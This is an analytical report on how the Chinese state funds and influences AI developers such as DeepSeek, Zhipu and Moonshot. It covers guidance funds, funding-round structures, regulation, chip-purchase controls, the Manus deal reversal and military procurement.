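Three other Shanghai funds invest through outside managers. In January 2026 they chose 17 sub-funds, six of them for AI, from 53 applicants. They plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the sub-funds' 22.89 billion total, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). That is about 21% of the money. If a typical sub-fund bought 10% of a start-up, the Shanghai funds would have an economic interest of about 2%, but the start-up's registry entry would name only the sub-fund.

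Local governments have often invested to attract businesses as well as to earn a financial return. Many guidance funds required their managers to invest a certain amount in the city that supplied the money, which gave start-ups a reason to open an office or factory there. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told governments not to create funds to attract businesses and encouraged them to relax local investment requirements.

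State-owned companies also invest. China Mobile has an investment subsidiary, while China Telecom bought a stake in DeepSeek under its own name. For both carriers, an AI developer is a possible customer as well as an investment. State-controlled insurers and stockbrokers invest too, and a broker may also hope to earn fees when the AI company it backs goes public.

The state has become the main source of money for Chinese investment funds. Chen reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data company Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Part of the rise came about because foreign venture capital firms and private Chinese investors pulled back, which would raise the state's share even if the state invested no more than before.

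### The National AI fund

The central government's main AI fund is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, or National AI Fund. It grew out of the government's chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which people in the industry call the Big Fund. The government set up the Big Fund in 2014 and opened its third phase in May 2024.

| Level | Size (billion yuan) | Where the money comes from |
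|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 | 19 shareholders, including the finance ministry, the state development bank's investment arm and large state-owned banks |
| National AI fund | 60.06 | 60 from the Big Fund's third phase, and the rest from the fund's manager |
| First investment in DeepSeek | About 0.98 | The National AI fund |

The shareholder list comes from TrendForce, a market research company. zhangxinyue (2025) identifies the third phase as the AI fund's only limited partner. It supplied 99.9% of the money, but a separate firm, Guozhi Investment, manages the fund. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* describes the management firm as belonging to a Shanghai state asset manager. Here too, the funder and the manager are separate, but both belong to the state.

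The finance ministry owns about 17% of the Big Fund's third phase. Multiplying the stakes at each level of ownership gives the ministry an economic interest of only about 0.05% in DeepSeek after the first round. That figure greatly understates the state's role in the fund, because most of the other shareholders are also state bodies.

The National AI fund has a 13-year term and a mandate to "invest early" and "invest small". Its investment in DeepSeek doesn't fit that mandate well, because DeepSeek was already one of the world's best-known AI developers and the deal valued it at hundreds of billions of yuan.

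### Counting state-linked deals

Government-linked investors joined fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the investment-data company PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). The figures count deals regardless of the size of the state's stake, so a city fund that buys 1% of a company counts as much as one that buys half.

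The increase is large, but most AI deals still had no government-linked investor. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) counts just over 1,000 Chinese AI deals in 2025, so about 14% of them included one.

That 14% can be reconciled with the state's 90% share of committed capital because PitchBook counts investors in companies, while Zerone tracks money going into funds, across all industries. If PitchBook treated every privately managed fund with state money as government-linked, its share would probably be far higher than 14%. The 140 deals are therefore best read as cases where the state's presence was fairly visible, and they are weak evidence of how much state money reached start-ups indirectly.

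State investors are especially active in chips. Kaidi Gao, a PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the state invests in the sectors it can most readily address, such as semiconductors, computing infrastructure and hardware. A chip factory needs large sums for many years, and the government can see what it has paid for, while a model developer mostly needs researchers and computing time.

### DeepSeek's first outside money

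DeepSeek long relied on money from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. In April 2026 Liang invested more of his own money, which raised his direct stake from about 1% to 34% and his total stake, including indirect holdings, to about 84%. DeepSeek then opened talks with outside investors.

In May several news outlets reported that the state would lead DeepSeek's funding round. TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* based this on a Financial Times report of talks, and acknowledged later in the article that the deal had not closed. Lazarus went further and wrote that DeepSeek's first outside cheque "came from the Chinese government".

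The round closed in June with a different list of investors. 叶 (2026), in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, gives these amounts from media reports, which DeepSeek and its investors had not confirmed:

| Investor | Amount (billion yuan) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 39% |
| Tencent | 10 | 20% |
| Battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund | 5 | 10% |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith (3 each) | 12 | 24% |
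| Loyal Valley and Shixiang (1.5 each) | 3 | 6% |
| National AI fund | 0.98 | 2% |
| **Total** | **About 51** | **100%** |

The state did not lead the round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) confirms that Liang was the largest backer, despite earlier speculation about the Big Fund. The Big Fund took part only through the National AI fund, which supplied about 2% of the round and about 3% of the money from outside investors.

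Reported valuations after the round ranged from about 338 billion to 400 billion yuan. On those figures, 0.98 billion yuan would buy between 0.25% and 0.29% of the company. The registry change in July put the fund's stake at about 0.28% and the other investors' partnership at 8.52%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Both stakes imply much the same value for the company:

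0.98 billion ÷ 0.28% ≈ 350 billion yuan

30 billion ÷ 8.52% ≈ 352 billion yuan

That matches the low end of the $52 billion to $59 billion range in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to find in the registry. DeepSeek had 16.45 million yuan of registered capital after the July change. Subtracting the two new shareholders' capital leaves 15 million, the amount DeepSeek would have had after Liang raised its original 10 million by half in April. Liang led the round in that he reportedly put in the most money, but he gained no new stake in July. His 20 billion may have included the April payment, or it may have gone in without creating new shares.

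The claim that only the state gained a vote holds up better, though only for outside investors. 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, relays a report on the terms by The Information, a US technology news site. Commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years. They received financial information and priority in later funding rounds instead. The National AI fund invested directly, kept its vote and avoided the five-year restriction. It was therefore the only outside investor with a vote, and Liang kept nearly all the other votes.

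A shareholder with 0.28% of the votes can't decide anything in a company with a dominant founder. Under Chinese company law, changes to a company's charter or capital need two-thirds of the votes, and shareholders need 10% to call a special meeting. But a direct shareholder of any size can read the minutes and financial reports and ask to inspect the accounts. Unless a separate agreement gives the fund special powers, as a golden share would, the main advantage of its stake is probably access to information.

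A state investor who spoke to 叶 offered two explanations for the fund's special treatment. The first was that a direct stake expresses the will of the state and has a stabilising effect, and the second was that a state fund can satisfy later audits more easily if it exercises its own shareholder rights. DeepSeek's second round supports the audit explanation. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that some state investors stayed out because their own requirements ruled out this kind of structure. The fund's vote may therefore reflect the rules for managing public money as much as a wish to influence DeepSeek.

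### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July, with an initial target of 50 billion yuan. Gonzalez (2026), *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that the company increased the target twice and that analysts saw the deal as preparation for a stock market listing. DeepSeek ultimately raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported in October that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the round.

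智东西's summary of that report puts the state's share of the second round at 27%, compared with 2% in the first. The November registry change makes it possible to check this. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the new partnership, so the whole partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion. The remaining 1 billion matches the National AI fund's reported second investment, and the fund isn't among the new partners. Applying the partners' percentages to 104.5 billion gives these amounts:

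| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Implied amount (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two investors linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chip maker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | Invested directly | 1.0 |
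| **Total** | | **28.7** |

The total is 27% of the round, so these are probably the investors that The Information counted. This is a broad definition of state investment because it includes listed companies with private shareholders and funds that may contain money from other investors. But it leaves out any state money inside the private venture funds.

The state's votes rose much less than its investment. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that investors in the second partnership have no vote either. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, confirms that both partnerships have the same managing partner, Liang's Hangzhou Chengce. From the registered capital, DeepSeek's ownership after the second round works out as follows:

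| Holder | Approximate stake | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Owners from before the outside rounds | 75.3% | Mostly Liang |
| First-round partnership | 7.0% | Liang's company |
| Second-round partnership | 17.3% | Liang's company |
| National AI fund | 0.4% | The fund |

The fund's 0.4% stake is an estimate. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the partnership's new stake, and the difference is worth about 1 billion yuan at the round's price.

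State-linked investors therefore have an economic interest of about 5% in DeepSeek but only about 0.4% of the votes. If Liang still has 84% of the older shares, he has an economic interest of about 63% and at least 88% of the votes. China Mobile paid 8 billion yuan for about 1.3% of DeepSeek, a stake that carries no voting rights under the reported terms.

### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, took state money earlier and from more places. In 2024 a state-owned company from Beijing's Haidian district led a round that valued Zhipu at about 20 billion yuan. In March 2025 state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested roughly 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan respectively.

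Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its prospectus gives a fuller account of its owners than the registry does. The founders and associated shareholders, who have agreed to vote together, hold the largest bloc. The other holders include private technology companies, venture funds and local state investors, and none of them has control. Hong Kong's listing rules generally require early investors' special rights, such as vetoes, to end when a company lists.

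By June 2026 Zhipu's market value had reached $95 billion, more than 30 times its 2024 valuation. The Beijing investors had bought in well before Zhipu's success was clear, while the National AI fund came to DeepSeek long after DeepSeek's was. But the Beijing investors' early entry did not make Zhipu state-controlled.

The best-documented stake in Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi chatbot, belongs to Alibaba, a private company. Alibaba disclosed that by March 2024 it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million, though later rounds will have reduced that share. Lazarus cites Moonshot's $700 million round in January 2026 as an example of large deals with state-backed capital, but doesn't name a state investor. Moonshot was worth about $30 billion by June, so even a large state investment could have bought only a small percentage.

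In late April 2026 the NDRC also told Moonshot, the start-up StepFun and ByteDance not to accept US capital without explicit government approval, Lazarus reports. Officials had apparently become worried after the US company Meta bought the AI start-up Manus. The US government had already restricted American investment in Chinese AI. With fewer foreign investors, Chinese developers are likely to rely more on domestic money, much of which comes from the state.

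### Does state money bring control?

TNW argued in May that having the state-backed Big Fund as lead investor would bring DeepSeek government customers and protection from regulators, but that the fund would expect political alignment in return. It might want stricter content controls, a preference for domestic customers, or limits on DeepSeek's open release of its models. The Big Fund did not become the lead investor, but a small state shareholder might still expect some of these things. A founder may also find it hard to ignore a fund backed by the finance ministry, however few votes it has.

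State investors can have leverage over a company without holding votes. Chinese venture contracts, including those with state funds, often require founders to buy back an investor's shares if the company fails to go public by a certain date. A founder who can't afford the buyback has reason to accommodate the fund. A telecom carrier that is both a shareholder and a supplier of computing power could also offer better terms to a cooperative company.

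DeepSeek best supports the view that state money follows success and then stays passive. It released its R1 model in January 2025, about 17 months before its first outside funding round, and state investors paid high prices on terms that Liang had set. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted its investors and gave them little information, and that those who asked for better terms generally found no room to negotiate. Some state investors also had ordinary commercial motives. CITIC Securities, for example, is both investing in DeepSeek and preparing its listing.

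The state often invests in smaller companies before private investors do. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares government and private venture funds. Government funds tended to choose firms with weaker early signs of success, but those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors also tended to follow the government's investments. This is good evidence that the state doesn't only invest in firms that already look successful, though it doesn't show whether the government influenced what the firms did.

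State control probably depends more on a company's bargaining power than on the size of the state's stake. DeepSeek had more willing investors than it needed, so it could turn away any who wanted a say in the company. A small start-up whose only serious offer comes from a city fund has to accept the fund's terms. Many start-ups must be in that position, because the state supplies most of the money for Chinese investment funds. State money is therefore more likely to bring control over little-known companies than over famous ones.

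Investment contracts would be better evidence, because they include board seats, vetoes and buy-back clauses that the registry leaves out. DeepSeek reportedly plans to apply for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, at the end of 2026. Its prospectus would have to disclose any special voting arrangements, and should show whether the National AI fund has more power than a 0.4% stake would normally give it.

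## How the party-state influences companies it does not own

State investors hold few votes in DeepSeek, but officials have many other ways to influence a private AI company. They can take a seat on a subsidiary's board, refuse to register a model, stop an engineer from flying abroad or cancel the sale of the whole business. Scholars often refer to the government and the Communist Party together as the "party-state" because party bodies direct the ministries.

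### Golden shares

A golden share is typically a 1% stake in a subsidiary that holds an internet or media licence, and it carries rights far beyond 1% of the votes. One major buyer is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, set up with the finance ministry.

ByteDance is the clearest case among the large AI developers. In April 2021, a company owned by the fund and two other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance says the stake was required for Chinese media licences and does not affect its business outside China.

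One director in three cannot outvote the other two, so the share's power depends on any vetoes that come with it. ByteDance has not published the agreement. Weibo, a social media company whose subsidiary has a similar state shareholder, had to disclose more because it sells shares abroad. Its filings describe a veto over certain content decisions and some of the subsidiary's future fundraising.

Golden shares seem designed mainly to control news and video. It isn't known whether ByteDance's state director has ever influenced an AI product, or whether any AI start-up has granted a golden share.

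### Party committees

The party's charter requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the party organisation has no such formal power. Its job is to promote party policy, lead the trade union and encourage the firm to obey the law.

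According to party figures, 73% of private firms had a party organisation at the end of 2017. The figure is a poor measure of influence, since a branch that holds study sessions counts the same as one whose secretary is a senior executive.

ByteDance's party secretary was an executive and an editor-in-chief. In April 2018 regulators shut down the company's popular joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised, promised to strengthen party work and said the company would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The party secretary called for the correct political direction in every product line, including the recommendation algorithms.

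The party committee gave ByteDance a way to show obedience, but the pressure to obey came from the regulator's shutdown. More recent evidence from inside AI companies is scarce. Minutes showing that a committee had changed a product or an appointment would be far more informative than another count of party branches.

### Registration and security review of models

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The rules exempt models used only for research or inside a company.

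The technical document that regulators adopted in 2024 sets out what an assessment involves. It is the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Assessors sample the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

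A young company can't launch a chatbot in China without registering it with the CAC, which gives the agency considerable power over the company. But refusals are not routine, since the CAC had registered 346 services by March 2025. The agency also acts after launch, and said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not the applications it rejects or delays, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats politically favoured firms more gently.

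### Laws on cooperation with state security

Under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, organisations and citizens must support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for investigations. These duties apply equally to private and state-owned companies.

Lawyers disagree about how much the wording of Article 7 matters. A Chinese law firm working for Huawei argued in 2018 that no law lets the state order a company to plant a "back door" in its equipment. Donald Clarke, who also disputed Huawei's account of its ownership, replied that the limits of the law did not matter, because a company could not rely on a Chinese court to protect it from the security services' demands. Clarke's argument is stronger, but it concerns what the state could do, and it would hold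 even if parliament repealed Article 7.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to document a company's cooperation with the state. Its privacy policy states that it stores user data in China, and Italy's data protection authority restricted the app in January 2025. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but did not publish the evidence. Because Chinese law makes intelligence requests secret, the lack of a proven case is weak evidence either way.

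### Government customers

Government bodies and state-owned companies can reward an AI firm with contracts and data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines Chinese facial-recognition firms that won police contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later produced more software for both commercial and government customers. A company with such contracts has reason to stay on good terms with the police even if nobody threatens it.

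A customer's leverage over a company depends on how the company earns its money. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", built on DeepSeek's models, for office work. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models for free, so a district can use them without becoming an important source of income for the company. Zhipu is more exposed to pressure from customers. According to its prospectus, it earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own systems. Those customers include both state bodies and private companies, so the figure doesn't show how much Zhipu would lose by offending the government.

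### Guidance on foreign chips

State-supported data centres have to use domestic chips, but officials control what private companies buy with their own money less formally, by telling them which Nvidia chips they may buy. These instructions usually become public only through leaks. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip made for China.

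A year later a different agency, MIIT, asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report their plans to buy another chip, the RTX PRO 5500, and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). The original report, Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, relied on two unnamed people and linked the change to a shortage of computing power for chatbots and agents. Nvidia publicly complained about both China's limits on US imports and US export controls.

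No published rule sets a penalty for ignoring this guidance, but companies may follow it anyway because the same agencies control licences, project approvals and imports.

### Travel by AI staff

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint in May 2026, described how China had extended these restrictions to people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some founders, executives and researchers now need official approval before going abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

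The new policy goes further than earlier practice. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, and in 2025 officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. The people who described the new policy did not know how many staff it covered or how senior they had to be. The policy could backfire, since an ambitious engineer who expects to be covered has a reason to emigrate early.

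Chinese authorities routinely use exit bans to stop people under investigation from leaving the country (Fortune, 2026). Travel-approval lists are a separate tool, covering people who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

### Foreign money and the sale of Manus

The NDRC uses both informal guidance and formal orders to control foreign investment in AI. It informally told Moonshot and others to refuse unapproved US capital, an instruction that became public when Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) cited unnamed sources. Accounts differ slightly on who received the instruction. According to a corrected Reuters report, regulators decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance but did not necessarily tell the company.

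The best-documented formal order blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Its Chinese founders had closed their offices in China in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy the business that December for more than $2 billion. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) points out that Manus had no model of its own and ran on Western ones.

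The deal formally took place outside China. The buyer was a Delaware company and the public seller a Singaporean one, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. But in March 2026 the NDRC summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them not to leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

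On 27 April the NDRC announced that its security review office had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), was a single sentence and gave no reasons. It did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

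Lawyers have therefore had to infer the reasoning. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) argues that the NDRC used a security review because China's list of restricted technology exports did not specifically cover AI agents or large language models. A security review requires only a possible threat to national security, and it allows officials to reverse a completed deal. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) gives export controls more weight and adds concerns about Chinese data, skilled staff and an apparent attempt to escape Chinese regulation. Morgan Lewis better explains why the NDRC chose a security review. Zhou's longer list of motives is plausible but impossible to check against a one-sentence order.

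The review rules also define control broadly. According to Zhou, a foreign investor with less than half the shares can count as having control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. By that standard, a foreign investor holding a 1% golden share with a veto over fundraising could have control.

The order worked, and Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By October, it had raised $500 million (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

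Morgan Lewis expects such orders to be easier to enforce when the founders have family in China or the buyer does business there. Manus met the first condition, at least in that the founders' own freedom was at stake.

The government is also discouraging new companies from basing themselves offshore. The law firm Withers reports that China's securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong through their Chinese entity instead of an offshore parent. That would keep the group's parent company under Chinese law.

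### Three accounts of state control

In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to state control of Chinese firms. Like large state-owned companies, large private ones dominated their markets, received subsidies, had close ties to officials and carried out state policy. The founders or controllers of 95 of the top 100 private firms had belonged to bodies such as people's congresses or political advisory conferences. Milhaupt and Zheng argued that the state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones.

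Milhaupt and Zheng argued that firms and the state influence each other. A well-connected firm can use the state to win subsidies or keep out competitors, so close ties don't prove that a firm obeys the state. Membership of an advisory body is also weak evidence of state control, because officials tend to invite entrepreneurs who have already succeeded.

The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the system has changed since then. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) and later work, they argue that the state used to steer markets to develop the economy, but the party now puts its own political survival and security first. They point to party organisations inside firms, state investment in private companies and demands for political loyalty from business, including foreign business.

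They also argue that this leads other governments to see private Chinese firms as agents of the state and restrict them, which makes Chinese leaders feel less secure. Manus fits that pattern. Morgan Lewis notes that when the NDRC asserted authority over a company in Singapore, it gave US regulators grounds to treat other relocated start-ups as still Chinese.

Other scholars emphasize bargaining more. Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) describes a system in which top leaders set broad goals, agencies compete to carry them out and companies lobby for relief. In its account, regulation swings between neglect and harsh campaigns because bad news reaches top leaders late. The economist Chenggang Xu has long stressed rivalry between regions, which gives a firm some choice of patrons. Zhipu, for example, has state investors from four cities. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term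 "managed pluralism" for a system that allows many competing interests within limits the state sets.

The rules on generative AI support the bargaining account. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and to retrain a model within three months of a bad output. After objections from companies and academics, the final version called for "effective measures" to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research. It is less clear whose objections mattered.

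All three accounts can explain a private company that obeys an order. They differ on what should happen in other cases:

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership is a poor guide | Large private and state-owned firms respond to the same order in much the same way | State-owned firms comply while similar private firms refuse |
| Party-state capitalism | Security and party control win even at a high economic cost | Leaders relax security measures whenever growth suffers |
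| Bargaining | Results depend on a firm's usefulness and its allies among agencies and cities | Strong and weak firms get the same treatment, whatever they ask for |

### A test: the H200

Nvidia's H200 chip is a fairly good test of this influence because the companies' interests were clear. Chinese AI developers were short of computing power, and the US government had agreed to let them buy the chip. But the Chinese government held up their purchases. The NDRC had to approve each one individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, and for months few chips, if any, got through.

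Officials held back from allowing purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because they feared that a flood of American chips would undercut Chinese chip makers. They also cited cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In July 2026 they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that the companies had to justify each request, including why a Chinese chip would not do. They could use the H200s only for training and had to run finished models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026).

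*China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the total under discussion was below 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, those chips provide only about 1% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated was already in China.

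EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, describes records of US licences for 75,000 Nvidia chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, although the Financial Times put the limit at up to 100,000. Each company had brought in about 13% of the lower figure. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese officials wanted the remaining chips kept outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

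The companies gave up most of what they wanted, and the government made small concessions. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to EconoTimes, which cited a Reuters report. Beijing may therefore not be the only reason there were few deliveries after August.

Milhaupt and Zheng's argument holds up well. ByteDance and Tencent are private, yet they followed instructions that deprived them of scarce computing power. State funding still made a difference, because state-supported data centres had to use domestic chips, while private companies could apply for exceptions.

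The result fits less well with the idea that security comes first. Officials accepted slower AI development to protect domestic chip makers, which is partly a security goal, but they loosened the restriction when the shortage became serious. The analysts Feng interviewed saw this as a compromise to ease the training bottleneck while Chinese chip makers caught up, which looks more like traditional industrial policy.

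Bargaining could explain why the largest developers were first in line for chips, but a government that only wanted the best Chinese models would have chosen the same companies without any lobbying. The companies' applications and the NDRC's replies would help settle the question. If a company with strong local backing got more chips than an equally capable rival, bargaining would be the better explanation.

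Instead of resisting openly, the companies could also use Nvidia chips in other countries. ByteDance already rented a large cluster in Malaysia. Officials apparently accepted this, since they told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The government seems to have cared more about who supplied data centres in China than about whether ByteDance used American chips.

### How other governments compare

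The US government uses several of the same tools. Zhou compares the Chinese security review with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, whose reviews can also look past a deal's formal structure and lead to a forced sale. Since January 2025, separate US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI. The US government also takes a 25% cut of H200 sales to China.

Governments outside China also hold shares in companies. The Trump administration has taken stakes in dozens of them, according to *The updated list of Trump ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The US Department of War became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, through a deal that included $400 million of preferred stock and guaranteed minimum prices.

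Informal pressure exists in the United States too. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after firing him, and said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", as *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts. A similar statement from Alibaba's board would look like strong evidence of state control.

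China differs from the United States mainly in how many of these tools it can use on the same company and how little the company can do to resist them. A Chinese AI developer may have a party committee, need political approval for its chatbot and need permission to send a researcher to a conference. American companies face no close equivalent to any of these, and they can sue their government with a real chance of winning.

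Outsiders can also find out more about what US officials decide than about what Chinese officials decide. In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives released normally confidential licensing records that listed how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for each buyer in China. The NDRC's approvals of the same chips are known only from anonymous sources.

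## What is known of links between AI companies and the military

The US government justifies many of its restrictions on Chinese technology companies by citing their ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The public evidence for those ties ranges from signed contracts to little more than a shared regulator.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, companies and facilities between civilian and military uses. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. Its main aims are to let the PLA draw on civilian technology and to make the inefficient state arms groups compete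 with outside suppliers. Procurement reforms have opened more military contracts to civilian bidders, with mixed success.

Xi heads a party commission on military-civil fusion that dates from 2017. The Central Military Commission commands the PLA, and SASTIND, an agency under MIIT, oversees the defence industry. The NDRC does economic planning for the body that would mobilise the country in a war. MIIT and the NDRC, two of the civilian agencies behind the national computing network, therefore have military connections, and US officials sometimes treat a company's link to either agency as a link to the armed forces.

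Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say that the reasons are unclear and that the goals for the defence sector haven't changed. One plausible reason is that the phrase became a liability abroad, since under US law a company can be put on a Pentagon list for being a "military-civil fusion contributor". If so, counting how often officials use the phrase is a poor way to measure the policy.

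### Contracts, laboratories, models and data centres

People often run together four quite different links between an AI company and the military.

| Link | Example | Would the company know? |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract | A firm sells image-recognition software to a PLA unit | Yes, unless it sells through a middleman |
| Shared laboratory | Company engineers and a defence institute do research together | Yes, though perhaps not how the military uses the results |
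| Publicly available model | A PLA researcher downloads a free model | Usually not |
| Shared data centre | A defence institute rents chips in the same building as a start-up | Usually not |

In 2018 Baidu set up a joint laboratory on command and control with a research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested a military AI system on Baidu's Ernie chatbot, and Baidu's shares fell sharply. Baidu replied that the researchers had used publicly available functions and that it had no business relationship with them or their university.

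The laboratory is much better evidence of cooperation than the chatbot test, although it is unclear whether the laboratory still operates. Reuters reported in November 2024 that PLA researchers had also built a military chatbot on Llama, a model that the US company Meta lets people download. Few people would call Meta a Chinese military supplier on that basis, and the same standard should apply to Baidu.

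### What procurement notices show

Contracts are the best-documented links between AI companies and the military. In a study for CSET, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the results by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" includes logistics systems and virtual-reality platforms, so the contracts do not necessarily involve weapons.

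The notices list 1,560 winners. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parents where possible.

| Type of supplier | What the study found |
|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | The biggest winners were CETC, the space and missile group CASC, and the weapons maker Norinco |
| Research institutions | Mostly defence-linked universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, plus some civilian universities |
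| "Nontraditional vendors" | Nearly three-quarters of the 338, with 764 contracts between them; two-thirds of these firms date from after 2010 |

State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions took 11 of the top 15 places. The nontraditional vendors won more contracts than either of the other groups, but there were about 250 of them, so they averaged about three each.

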